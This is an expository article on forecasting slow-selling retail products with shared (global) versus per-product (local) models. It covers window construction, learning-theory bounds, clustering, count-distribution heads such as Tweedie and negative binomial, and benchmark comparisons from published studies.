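The forecaster slides a window along each product-store series. Each position of the window gives one row, with the sales inside the window as inputs and the sales that followed as the target. Suppose that over six days product A sold 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2 units, and product B sold 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. A three-day window gives three rows for each product.

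| Product | Three days before | Two days before | One day before | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster stacks the rows of all products and chooses the function whose outputs come closest to the targets. The function may be a linear regression, a neural network or a set of decision trees. Two of product B's rows have the same inputs but different targets, so no function can match both. A function fitted by least squares outputs the average of the two targets, 0.5.

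Many short sales histories together make a long table. With a 28-day window, a product with 100 days of sales supplies 72 rows, so 1,000 such products supply 72,000, from which a linear regression has to estimate only 28 weights and a constant. *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting* (2024) describes a table of about 80 million rows, covering every M5 product in each store, each state and the whole country. Each row spans 62 days, 61 as inputs and one as the target. Longer windows leave fewer rows per product. A 90-day window leaves only ten for a product with 100 days of sales, and none for a product launched two months ago unless the forecaster pads its record.

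A store usually needs forecasts for several days. The forecaster can feed each day's forecast back in as if it were a sale, add the number of days ahead to the inputs, or fit a function that outputs all the days at once. Feeding forecasts back is awkward for low-volume products, because a forecast of 0.1 units is unlike any day's sales in the training table.

Even a global model as simple as a linear regression reproduces the shrinkage of the gamma-Poisson model. Suppose again that a group's sales rates follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 20 days, and that the regression is fitted to 28-day windows by least squares. For a product with y sales in the window, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the pooled estimate, (2 + y) ÷ (20 + 28). This estimate is linear in y, so with enough rows the regression's constant approaches 2/48, or 0.042,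 and its weight on each of the 28 days approaches 1/48, or 0.021. The forecaster doesn't have to specify the gamma distribution or estimate its parameters. If sales rates drift over time, the fitted weights will also be larger on recent days, and if the inputs include the weekday or the price, the regression will estimate a single response to them for all products.

### Why one function can match a thousand

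A local algorithm takes one series and returns a forecasting function for it, while a global algorithm takes a whole set of series and returns a single function for all of them. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) proves that, for any set of series, for every local algorithm there is a global algorithm that produces the same forecasts, and vice versa. This contradicts the assumption that one function must treat different products alike, which had long led researchers to recommend global models only for groups of similar series.

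One direction is trivial. Given a global function, a local algorithm can ignore the series in front of it and return that function every time. The other direction has three steps:

1. A local algorithm is a fixed rule, so if two products have identical histories, it gives them identical forecasts.
2. Each history in the set therefore goes with exactly one forecast.
3. A list of all the histories, each with its forecast beside it, is thus itself a function from histories to forecasts. A flexible enough model, such as a high-order polynomial, can reproduce the list exactly.

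The proof does not assume that the products are similar. One function can forecast both milk and vacuum-cleaner bags because their sales histories differ, and the function can give different forecasts for different histories.

The argument holds only if the inputs include the product's own sales. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of forecasting ice cream and umbrellas from the temperature alone. On a 25-degree day, both products have the same input but need different forecasts, so no shared function can forecast both correctly. A retailer that forecast from only price and weekday would have the same problem.

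The proposition shows that a suitable function exists, but not how to find it. The function in the proof only copies the local forecasts, so it is no more accurate than they are, and the estimated sales rate of a product with ten sales still has 32% uncertainty.

### What a short window leaves out

The proof also requires the function to take the entire history as input. Most global models use only a window of recent sales, so they give the same forecast for two products that match in that window, even if their earlier sales differ. A local method could forecast these products differently.

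A single function of the last 28 days' sales gives the same forecast to any two products whose sales matched on each of those days. Fast-selling products almost never match this way, but low-volume products often do. In the gamma-distributed group, 17% of all 28-day windows contain no sales. Suppose two products have both sold nothing for 28 days, but one sold ten units in the 72 days before that and the other sold none. A regression on 28-day windows forecasts 0.042 units a day for both. With 100-day windows, it forecasts 0.100 for the first and 0.017 for the second.

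A longer window is therefore the natural remedy, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend one on theoretical grounds. They fitted linear regressions with more and more past periods to each of their data sets. Accuracy improved on most of them as the window grew, often with a jump once it covered a full seasonal cycle. The two exceptions were both intermittent data sets, one of weekly profits on individual products from the Chicago supermarket chain Dominick's and the other of monthly car part sales. Longer windows made those forecasts worse, and the researchers had no good explanation. Part of the reason may be that they measured accuracy by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast. When most periods have no sales, a better estimate of the average rate need not reduce absolute error.

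In preliminary experiments on intermittent series, Damato and colleagues also found that window length made no difference to accuracy unless the window was very short. They used 112 days for the M5 data, four times the 28 days they were forecasting. That window contains about 11 sales of a product that sells 0.1 units a day, but usually none of a product that sells once in 200 days.

Other inputs can separate products whose windows look the same. One is the average sales rate since launch, which summarises the whole history in a single column. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tried something close to this with a neural network that used 12 past periods. Dividing each series by its own scale reduced MASE by 5% compared with using raw sales, but raised the ordinary absolute error by 2%. When they gave the network the scale as an extra input, the absolute error was 0.4% lower than with raw sales. Price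 helps too, since a product that goes on promotion tomorrow should have a different forecast from one that does not. Brand, pack size and category help the function draw on the sales of similar products when a product has almost none itself.

Many retail models, such as those in *The cost of ensembling* (2025), also use an identifier for each product and store. An identifier lets the function treat one product differently from the others, which can undo the sharing between products. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that if a linear regression has an identifier for every series and multiplies each one by every other input, it is equivalent to a separate regression for each series. For a product with ten sales, that regression has all the weaknesses of a local model.

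Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, trained models on public retail data with a fifth of the items left out, then used them to forecast the missing items from those items' recent sales. One model was LightGBM, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees, with the item's label among the inputs. Its scaled error on the missing items was up to 0.311 higher than when it had trained on them, a large increase given that its errors on most of the data sets were between 0.3 and 0.8. Its forecasts totalled as little as two thirds of actual sales. Without the label, the error rose by at most 0.061. A neural network that carries a summary of each item's recent sales forward day by day also used labels, but its error rose by at most 0.040. The missing items were existing products with sales histories, so the test did not cover new products. Still,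 a retailer that keeps changing its range has reason to prefer attributes to labels, because a new product shares attributes with older ones.

### How sharing limits overfitting

A function fitted to past sales will usually do worse on future sales, because some of what it fitted was chance. The more functions the forecaster could have chosen, and the less data there was to choose with, the larger this gap can be. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard result from learning theory to compare the two approaches. With probability at least 1 − δ:

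future error < training error + √[ (ln M + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ (2 × N × K) ]

- K is the number of products and N the number of independent observations for each
- M is the number of different ways the forecaster could have chosen functions for the whole set
- both errors are averages over all the products, on a scale from 0 to 1

The local and global approaches differ only in M. When a local method picks one of 1,000 functions for each of K products, M is 1,000^K, the number of possible combinations. A global method picks one function for all products, so M is the number of functions it can choose from.

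With 1,000 products, 100 days of sales for each and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(2 ÷ δ) is 3.7 and 2 × N × K is 200,000. If the local method chooses one smoothing weight per product from 1,000 possible values, M is 10^3000, ln(M) is 6,908, and the gap is √(6,912 ÷ 200,000), or about 0.19. If the global method fits one function with ten coefficients, each with 1,000 possible values, M is 10^30, ln(M) is 69, and the gap is √(73 ÷ 200,000), or about 0.02.

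The global function is much more complex than any one local function, yet its bound allows a gap only a tenth as large. It could have 1,000 coefficients before its bound was as loose as the local one. This is the theoretical case for large global models. A local method makes 1,000 separate choices, any of which can be wrong, even if it looks simple for each product.

The bound assumes independent observations, but sales on neighbouring days are related and the same weather affects all the products in a store. If such dependence reduced the useful data to a tenth, both gaps would be about three times as large, at 0.59 and 0.06. The researchers say that global models lose their guarantee when the series depend heavily on one another.

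It also covers the worst case, so it is far too loose to rank real forecasts of slow sellers. Suppose a forecaster predicts the probability that a product averaging 0.1 units a day will sell at all on a given day, and we score the forecast by squared error. A forecaster who knew the true probability would score 0.086, and one who always predicted zero would score 0.095. The difference of 0.009 is less than half of even the global gap.

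The bound also does not limit the training error. A function that forecasts the same number for every product has almost no gap but may forecast very badly. The comparison favours a global model only if it can fit past sales about as well as the local models do, and the equivalence proposition shows only that some function can. The bound applies to the average over all products. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that, for any single product, the local method has the better worst case when both methods choose from the same functions, because it fits that product alone.

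Their experiments agree with the theory's main prediction. On four collections of business, economic and tourism series, the local methods fitted past data more closely than the global ones but had a larger gap between past and future error. The 617 monthly series from the first M forecasting competition come from many fields and are not noticeably alike, yet one linear regression with 25 coefficients forecast them more accurately than every local method they tried. One of those methods, an automatic ARIMA procedure that fits a separate regression on past values to each series, needed about 1,600 parameters.

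On the Dominick's and car-parts data, a global regression with a very short memory beat the local methods by a wide margin. But none of those local methods was designed for intermittent sales, so the result does not show that a global model beats Croston's method or TSB.

Damato and colleagues ran a fairer test on more than 40,000 series, comparing global models with local ones built for intermittent sales. The local models and the smaller global ones used only past sales, not prices or calendar information, so any advantage of those global models came from how they used sales records. The best global model, a small neural network called TiDE, beat the local models on every measure on the M5 data. On the other data sets, global models were also generally better at the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles, which matter for stock.

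The exceptions are relevant to the slowest products. The simplest local method had the best RMSSE and the best 80% and 90% quantiles on 5,000 monthly series of spare parts for the British Royal Air Force, where the average gap between sales was 9.8 months. This method uses the distribution of a product's own past sales as the forecast and ignores their order. Local methods also beat a second small network on RMSSE on three of the five data sets. Military spare parts are not retail products, but these results suggest that a global model may help less when each series contains only a handful of sales.

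### Which products should share a function

A forecaster can also choose something between one function for all products and one for each, such as a function for each store, category or cluster of similar series. The bound still applies, with M counting the combinations of functions across groups. In the example of 1,000 products and ten coefficients per function, the gap is 0.02 for one group, 0.06 for ten and 0.19 for 100, which is as wide as the gap for separate smoothing weights. Splitting the products into groups lowers the bound only if it reduces the training error by more than it widens the gap.

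Splitting slow sellers into groups makes each group's estimates noisier. In the earlier Saturday example, pooling 1,000 products put a 20% uplift about seven standard deviations from no uplift. If the forecaster instead estimates the uplift separately in ten groups of 100, the distance falls to just over two. The same 20% uplift could then look like zero in one group and 40% in another.

Retailers often fit a separate model for each store, as did several leading entrants in the M5 competition. A retailer can also fit one model for each product across all its stores. The same item in ten stores is a natural group because its brand and size are the same and its price is usually similar. But the group is small, and if the item sells 0.1 units a day in each store, 100 days of history contain only about 100 sales.

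Clustering lets the data choose the groups. Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, compared three ways of doing it:

- by features, where the forecaster computes numbers such as the mean, variance and trend of each series and groups series with similar numbers
- by distance, where the forecaster compares the series directly after stretching them in time to line up their peaks
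- at random

They fitted a global model to each cluster. Because any one clustering may put a series in the wrong cluster, they also repeated this with each number of clusters from two to seven and averaged the six forecasts for each series. The table shows some of their results as symmetric percentage errors, where lower is better.

| Method | M3 monthly (1,428 series) | M4 monthly (48,000) | Tourism (427) | Hospital (767) |
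|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, one model per series | 14.14 | 13.53 | 15.07 | 17.46 |
| One global regression | 14.36 | 13.77 | 15.86 | 17.56 |
| Regressions on random clusters, averaged | 14.27 | 13.73 | 15.79 | 17.59 |
| Regressions on feature clusters, averaged | 13.91 | 13.00 | 15.16 | 17.43 |
| One global recurrent neural network | 14.82 | 14.21 | 15.99 | 19.80 |
| Networks on feature clusters, averaged | 14.33 | 13.65 | 16.39 | 19.30 |

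Clustering the series by their features reduced the global regression's error by up to 6%, while random clustering barely changed it. Among the averaged versions, random clusters did worst overall. Clustering made the networks less accurate on the tourism data. Exponential smoothing, which fits a separate model to each series, came close to the best results on every dataset except M4.

None of the eight data sets in the study contains retail sales, and the percentage error the study uses is almost meaningless for low-volume products, since any positive forecast on a day without a sale gets the maximum error of 200%. The clusters would also be less reliable, because the variance or trend of a series with ten sales is mostly chance. Grouping products by traits known in advance, such as brand or pack size, avoids this problem.

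The averaging is easier to justify. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the separate forecasts minus their variance. Suppose a product truly sells 0.10 units a day, and the models from two clusterings forecast 0.06 and 0.16. Their squared errors average 0.0026, while their mean, 0.11, has a squared error of 0.0001. The difference, 0.0025, is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging helps most when the separate forecasts err in different directions.

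### Why random groups can help

Montero-Manso and Hyndman had earlier split the M4 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear regression to each. The ten regressions were more accurate than both the single regression and the local methods. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full set, so similarity cannot explain the gain.

The forecaster needs forecasts only for the series in the training data, so a function fitted to a small group of products can benefit from fitting their peculiarities. A group of one is a local model. Suppose the shared function forecasts only a constant, the average rate of its group. In the gamma-distributed group, the variance of the true rates is 0.005, and 100 days of sales give each observed rate a random variance of 0.001. A single constant for 1,000 products has an average squared error of 0.0050 against their true rates.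 If the forecaster divides the products at random into groups of ten and uses each group's average, the error falls to 0.0046, because each product now contributes a tenth of its own forecast.

With ten days of history, the random variance rises to 0.01, and splitting the products into random groups of ten increases the error to 0.0055. Splitting breaks even at 20 days of history, which equals the group's rate parameter. With less history, chance causes most of the variation in the products' own records, so any splitting increases the error.

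Random splitting is therefore a crude way to add flexibility to a function that has too little. In this example, a function that takes each product's sales as inputs does much better. With 100 days of history, the pooled estimate has an error of 0.0008, about a sixth of the error from random groups. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that splitting helped mainly where a single linear regression was too simple for the data, and they do not recommend random groups as a method. Godahewa and colleagues, who used at most seven random clusters on the same M4 monthly series, found almost no gain.

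The forecaster can often give one function the information that would define the groups as inputs, instead of fitting a separate function to each group. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tried this on the full M4 collection of 100,000 series, which range from hourly to yearly. A single neural network had a MASE of 0.815, separate networks for each frequency had 0.763, and one network that took the frequency and other features of the series as inputs had 0.760. The last result was slightly better than the best local method's 0.762. Fitting one function also keeps all the data together, which matters more for products with few sales.

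### Choosing groups by their forecasting errors

Some methods group series by how well each model forecasts them, because grouping by similarity does not directly reduce forecast error. Slawek Smyl won the M4 competition using one such method, the ensemble of specialists. It first trains several global models, each on a random half of the series. After each round, it assigns every series to the two models that forecast it best on a held-out period, then trains the models again. Training stops when the held-out error begins to rise, and the final forecast for each series is the average of its two best models' forecasts. In the tests by Godahewa and colleagues, the ensemble was generally more accurate than a single global model but less accurate than averaging over clusters.

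*Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a safer version. It clusters series by held-out error, then uses the single global model for a series unless its cluster's model has proved better on the held-out data. On road-traffic data, this beat the global model at every horizon. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) treats the choice of groups as an optimisation problem. The candidate groups come from the product hierarchy, from attributes such as fuel and body type, and from clusters, with a penalty for each group to discourage having too many. Each series can also keep its own model.

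Traffic sensors record vehicles nearly all the time, but a low-volume product's sales give almost no evidence about which model forecasts it best. For example, a product might sell an average of 0.1 units a day and be tested on a held-out period of 28 days. If one model forecasts the true rate and another forecasts 0.05, the wrong model has the lower squared error whenever the product sells two units or fewer, which happens 47% of the time. Assigning such products to models one by one is therefore little better than chance, and products with unusually low sales in that period would be assigned to models that forecast too low. Whole categories or brands have enough sales to make the comparison meaningful.

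Adding data from other retailers and from other categories of the same chain seems to help little. Iyer and Dabbeeru trained their two models on each data set together with the others, which included both kinds of data, and neither model's error fell by more than 0.003.

### Searching other series for similar stretches

A forecaster can also share information without fitting a function at all. Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2020), in *Déjà vu*, forecast a series by finding others that once looked like it and averaging what happened to them next. Their procedure has seven steps:

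1. Remove the seasonal pattern, if the series has one.
2. Smooth the series to remove random variation.
3. Rescale it and the reference series to the same size.
4. Measure the distance between its history and the corresponding part of each reference series.
5. Average the later values of the closest reference series.
6. Return the result to the original scale.
7. Restore the seasonal pattern.

The spread of the matches' later values also gives a prediction interval. On the M1 and M3 competition data, the method was about as accurate as standard statistical methods, and a simple combination of it with exponential smoothing beat everything else tested. The paper suggests the method could suit products in one retail category and series too short to contain repeating patterns of their own.

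Several steps of the method fail for low-volume products. It skips the seasonal adjustment for any series with fewer than three full cycles. Smoothing spreads an isolated sale over the days around it, and a scale based on recent sales is zero when nothing has sold recently. Kang and colleagues mention a 2016 method by Nikolopoulos and others for intermittent series, which searches a product's own past for similar runs of consecutive periods with sales. A product that sells 0.1 units a day rarely sells on two consecutive days, so its history contains almost no runs to match.

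Searching many products' records for 28 days without a sale turns up thousands of perfect matches, which is the opposite problem. In the gamma-distributed group, sales after these stretches would average 0.042 units a day, exactly the forecast of the regression on 28-day windows.

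## Adapting shared models to sales that are mostly zero

The regression on 28-day windows outputs only the average sales to expect. A store that wants to avoid empty shelves also needs to know the chance of selling two or three units, so forecasters often build global models that output a probability distribution. For slow sellers, they have to decide how to put products with very different sales volumes on one scale, which distribution to use, and how to forecast several days ahead. They also have to decide how to treat days when the shelf was empty, because in a shared model those days affect every product's forecast.

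### Putting fast and slow products on one scale

Neural networks train poorly when some inputs are around 1 and others around 500, because their internal functions work well only over a limited range. The usual remedy is to divide each product's sales by their mean, so that a milk series averaging 500 units a day varies around 1. But this gives the slowest-selling products the largest inputs. If a product sells an average of 0.1 units a day, one at a time, each sale becomes an input of 10. If it sells one unit in 200 days, that sale becomes 200.

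Damato and colleagues therefore divide by the mean of the non-zero values. The sale of a single vacuum-cleaner bag becomes 1, a normal day's milk sales stay near 1, and zeros stay at zero. A product that sells 12 units at a time has the same inputs as one that sells single units on the same days, so the network can learn about the timing of sales from both. A window without sales has no non-zero mean, so it needs a default value. In the gamma-distributed group, 17% of 28-day windows have no sales.

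DeepAR, a neural network from Amazon, divides each product's sales by one plus their mean (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017). This divisor is never below one, so a sale of one unit never becomes more than 1. Bulk purchases can still become large. A product that sells 12 units at once every 120 days averages 0.1 a day, so its divisor is 1.1 and each sale becomes 10.9.

### Three distributions with room for zeros

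A distribution head turns a network's raw outputs into the parameters of a distribution. The raw outputs can be any number, so the head makes them positive with log(1 + e^x) or puts them between 0 and 1 with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it gives the actual sales. Damato and colleagues compare three heads for intermittent series.

- **Negative binomial**, with parameters r and p. The probability of selling y units is Γ(y + r) ÷ (Γ(r) × y!) × p^r × (1 − p)^y, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is r × (1 − p) ÷ p, the variance is the mean divided by p, and the chance of no sale is p^r.
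- **Hurdle-shifted negative binomial**, with an extra parameter π, the chance of any sale. The chance of no sale is 1 − π. The chance of selling y units, for y of one or more, is π times the negative binomial probability of y − 1.
- **Tweedie**, with mean μ, dispersion φ and power ρ, where ρ lies between 1 and 2. Sales are the sum of a Poisson number of purchases, each with a gamma-distributed size. The variance is φ × μ^ρ. The chance of no sale is e^−λ, where λ = μ^(2−ρ) ÷ (φ × (2 − ρ)) is the average number of purchases.

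The negative binomial uses the same two parameters for the zeros and for the sizes of sales. Suppose a store sells a brand of cat food on one day in 20, and the number of tins sold on those days is one plus a Poisson count with mean five, for an average of six. A negative binomial with the same overall mean and the same 95% chance of no sale gives a 32% chance of selling just one tin on a day with a sale, and a 4% chance of selling six. Its 97.5% quantile is three tins, but the correct one is six. The hurdle-shifted version can fit both the zeros and the sizes, because π controls only the zeros and r and p control only the sizes.

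All three Tweedie parameters affect both the zeros and the sizes, but the power ρ gives some control over the upper tail. With ρ near 1, purchases are all about the same size. With ρ near 2, most are small and a few are very large. The Tweedie is continuous above zero, so it treats 2.7 tins as a possible sale, and the forecaster has to round its quantiles. For the same reason, it is the only one of the three distributions that can forecast revenue, which need not be a whole number.

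The distributions also differ in how they handle scale. A count distribution gives probability only to whole numbers, so a forecaster cannot divide the target sales by a scale such as 2.5. Instead, the network divides only its inputs and multiplies the mean of the output distribution by the scale. For a negative binomial, this also changes the chance of a sale. With r at 0.2 and a mean of 0.1, the chance of no sale is 92%. A scale of 12 raises the mean to 1.2 and lowers the chance of no sale to 68%, but a product that sells in the same pattern but by the dozen should still have no sale on 92% of days. Products that sell in single units have a scale of one, so they don't have this problem. The hurdle-shifted version avoids it because π needs no rescaling, and the Tweedie avoids it because the forecaster can divide the sales beforehand.

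*Switch-Hurdle* (Muşat and Căbuz, 2026) describes a related head in a network for the Romanian retailer eMAG. The head removes the zero from the negative binomial and rescales the remaining probabilities, instead of shifting the distribution by one unit. On about 40,000 of the retailer's series, the network's total absolute error was 54.0% of sales, against 55.6% for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a larger network that uses prices and promotions, and 64.9% for DeepAR. On the M5 data, the network beat both on the competition's weighted score but had a slightly higher plain squared error than the TFT. The network was not tested with a different head, so the gains may come from other parts of its design.

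Their results also depended on the training target. On a tenth of the retailer's series, the same network's absolute error fell from 74.7% to 57.0% of sales when they trained it mainly to minimize absolute error instead of to fit the distribution. The error may have fallen because the forecasts were lower, rather than because they were better.

### The Tweedie loss in boosted trees

Retailers often use boosted trees, such as LightGBM, with a Tweedie loss. The trees output only the mean of the Tweedie distribution. With the parameter ρ set to 1.5, a common value, the loss for a forecast μ and actual sales y is 2 × (y ÷ √μ + √μ). Like squared error, the average loss over many rows with the same inputs is smallest when μ equals their average sales.

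Squared error gives errors of the same size equal weight, whatever the forecast. The slope of the Tweedie loss is (μ − y) ÷ μ^1.5, so it gives an error of a given size 1,000 times more weight when the forecast is 0.1 units than when it is 10. A shared model trained on squared error mostly fits the fast sellers, and the Tweedie loss partly corrects this.

The Tweedie loss leaves out φ, and without it the forecaster cannot work out the chance of a sale. With ρ at 1.5, a forecast of 0.1 units fits a 90% chance of no sale if φ is 6. If φ is 12, the same forecast fits a 95% chance of no sale, and purchases are twice as large when they happen. To get quantiles from trees, a forecaster can train a separate model for each quantile or use versions of the software that output every parameter of a distribution. Damato and colleagues tried the second approach with the full Tweedie density, but it failed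 on the M5 data for numerical reasons.

### Forecasting a month in one pass or day by day

DeepAR forecasts one day at a time and uses each day's result as an input for the next. To avoid feeding back a fraction of a unit, it draws a random value from its forecast distribution, usually 0 and sometimes 1, and treats that as the day's sales. Continuing to the end of the month gives one possible sequence of daily sales, and repeating the whole process many times gives a distribution of possible sales.

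Repeating the simulation takes a lot of computation. With 200 simulated futures, the default in the software that Damato and colleagues used, a 28-day forecast takes 5,600 steps per product. The 99% quantile then depends on the two highest of the 200 values. A network that outputs all 28 days at once runs only once per product, and drawing 10,000 values from its output takes little computation.

Simulated futures have an advantage when a store orders for a whole month, because they can preserve the link between days. Take the product with one sale in 50 days from the gamma-Poisson example. Its 95% quantile for 30-day sales is four units, partly because its true sales rate is uncertain, and a rate that is high on one day is high on every day. Drawing each day separately from the correct daily distribution loses this link, and the quantile falls to three. Salinas and colleagues tested the effect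 on Amazon sales by shuffling DeepAR's simulated values between futures, which removes the link between weeks but leaves each week's distribution unchanged. The pinball loss for nine-week totals at the 90% quantile rose by 10%.

DeepAR processes a sales series one period at a time and carries a summary of earlier periods forward. It also takes the week of the year, the time since launch and a broad product category as inputs, and it outputs a negative binomial distribution. Fast sellers are few and would rarely be selected if all series were sampled equally, so during training DeepAR samples each series in proportion to its scale factor, which is one plus its average sales. A product that sells 700 units a week is sampled about 400 times as often as one that sells 0.7.

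Salinas and colleagues trained DeepAR on weekly sales of the Amazon items that Seeger's team had used, and compared its pinball loss at the 50% and 90% quantiles with that of Amazon's 2016 model. The table gives average losses relative to the best earlier method on each data set. For the car parts, that method was a local negative binomial model.

| Method | All Amazon items | 39,700 faster-selling items | 1,046 car parts |
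|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Croston's method (50% quantile only) | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Network with a normal distribution | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Network with a negative binomial, no scaling | 0.93 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| DeepAR | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The gain was smaller on the full set, which includes the slow sellers. Scaling and weighted sampling, which the network in the fourth row lacks, also helped less there. For the median forecast of 12-week totals starting three weeks ahead, that network had a lower loss than DeepAR (0.86 against 0.99). The loss adds up errors over all items and divides by total sales, so fast sellers dominate it, and even the results on the full set are weak evidence about products that rarely sell.

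### Local and global models on 42,000 intermittent series

Damato and colleagues used the five data sets below. Only the M5 and UCI data are retail sales.

| Data | Series | History | Forecast | Average ADI | Average CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, Walmart stores | 30,490 | 1,941 days | 28 days | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| UCI, an online store | 1,191 | 76 days | 14 days | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Auto, car industry | 3,000 | 18 months | 6 months | 1.3 | 0.4 |
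| Carparts | 2,493 | 45 months | 6 months | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| RAF, military spare parts | 5,000 | 72 months | 12 months | 9.8 | 0.6 |

They tested five local models:

- In-sample quantiles reuse the spread of a product's own past sales.
- iETS smooths the chance of a sale and the size of a sale separately.
- GAS-NB is a negative binomial whose mean shifts after each observation, according to how well the distribution fitted it.
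- TweedieGP is a Tweedie distribution whose mean follows a flexible curve, which the method fits together with its uncertainty.
- Markov Walk combines a regression on past values with a random switch between sales and no sales, and assumes normally distributed errors.

The global models were a plain feed-forward network, TiDE, DLinear, DeepAR, two transformers (PatchTST and Autoformer) and LightGBM. TiDE avoids the heavy computation of a transformer, and DLinear is a linear model that treats the trend and the remainder separately. Damato's team trained each global model ten times with each head, from different random starting points, because a retailer that trains a model once gets only one of these results.

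The table compares the scores of the simplest local model with those of TweedieGP, the best local model on the M5 data. The quantile columns show pinball loss divided by the loss of in-sample quantiles on the training data, so lower is better.

| Data | Local model | RMSSE | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | In-sample quantiles | 0.98 | 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
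| M5 | TweedieGP | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| UCI | In-sample quantiles | 1.35 | 3.07 | 3.09 | 3.20 | 3.51 | 7.06 |
| UCI | TweedieGP | 1.35 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 7.07 |
| Auto | In-sample quantiles | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 4.16 |
| Auto | TweedieGP | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 2.62 |
| Carparts | In-sample quantiles | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
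| Carparts | TweedieGP | 0.59 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| RAF | In-sample quantiles | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| RAF | TweedieGP | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.10 |

On the sparsest data, UCI and RAF, the elaborate local model is no better than a list of past sales. At the 99% quantile, the UCI scores are around seven because 76 days of history contain, on average, less than one observation above that level, so a local model has almost nothing to estimate the quantile from.

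TiDE used a Tweedie head when it beat the local models on the M5 data. At the 99% quantile, TweedieGP came close to the global models but did not beat them. Most exceptions to the global models' advantage were on data from outside retail. In-sample quantiles did well on the RAF data, and TweedieGP beat DLinear, but not TiDE, on the Auto data at the 90% and 95% quantiles.

A newer comparison of local methods suggests why the RAF data are different. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, found that a fixed distribution had an RMSSE of 0.703 on the RAF data, against 0.702 for the best of eleven methods, so following recent changes in demand barely reduced the error. On 280 Walmart series, the fixed distribution scored 0.899 and the best method 0.830. But half of those Walmart series had a sale at least every two days or so, and a product that sells once a month may behave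 more like an aircraft part.

Bigger networks did not help. With a negative binomial head, the other four networks that Damato's team compared in detail scored within 0.02 of TiDE on average on the M5 data. On the 1,191 UCI series, TiDE scored better by 0.30 to 0.37. Autoformer and LightGBM were slow, and their accuracy varied so much from run to run that the team dropped them from the detailed comparison. TiDE and DLinear were stable and ran about ten times faster than TweedieGP on a laptop.

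This test probably understates what larger models can do in retail. The networks ran with default settings, and none of the models had price or promotion data. LightGBM got 100 rounds of tuning, but it had to work in raw units because the software could not rescale its inputs. Boosted trees did much better in the M5 competition, where entrants used prices and heavy tuning.

The choice of head mattered mainly in the extreme tail. The table shows how TiDE's scaled pinball loss changed when another head replaced the negative binomial. Negative numbers are improvements. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

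| Data | 95%, hurdle-shifted | 95%, Tweedie | 99%, hurdle-shifted | 99%, Tweedie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| UCI | +0.21 | +0.13 | −0.39 | −0.97 |
| Auto | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.23 |
| Carparts | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| RAF | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

The Tweedie head also reduced DLinear's loss at the 99% quantile on all five data sets, by 0.10 to 0.40. At lower quantiles no head was consistently best, and the researchers recommend choosing a head by testing at the quantile that matters for the decision. A store that aims to meet demand on 95% of days has little reason to switch from the negative binomial. All these scores are for single days or months, and TiDE and DLinear forecast in one pass, so the scores do not show how well the models would forecast the total over a delivery cycle.

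*Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series* (Mścisz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, provides a minor check outside retail. It used weekly shipments of 1,200 products from a label manufacturer, and 91% of the weekly values were zero. A global LightGBM had a weighted RMSSE of 0.259, against 0.283 for TSB and 0.362 for LightGBM fitted to each product separately, but forecasting zero every week did better than all three, at 0.247. For total demand over 13 weeks, LightGBM beat the zero forecast, with an absolute error of 77% of demand against 100% for the zero forecast. DeepAR failed, and in one test period its forecasts for all 1,200 products lay between 12.58 and 12.66 units, although average weekly demand was 1,428.

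### A retailer's data with gaps

Retail records also have missing days, and products are introduced and discontinued. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025) studied daily sales of hygiene products in 446 stores of a chain in Southeast Europe. The 46,841 product-store series had between two and 1,124 days of data. On average, a series had no sales on 492 of its 727 days, and about 21% of the data was missing.

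The researchers forecast 26 weeks of daily sales and scored the weekly totals. They fitted models to each of 27 product groups and to the whole category, with and without filling the gaps. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, had an RMSSE of 0.593 with one model per group and 0.613 with one model for the whole category. The TFT scored 0.945 and 1.708 in the same two setups. Forecasting each product's mean scored 1.476. N-BEATS and N-HiTS, two different networks, had identical scores on all eight measures for the whole category, so either both collapsed to the same forecast or the table contains an error.

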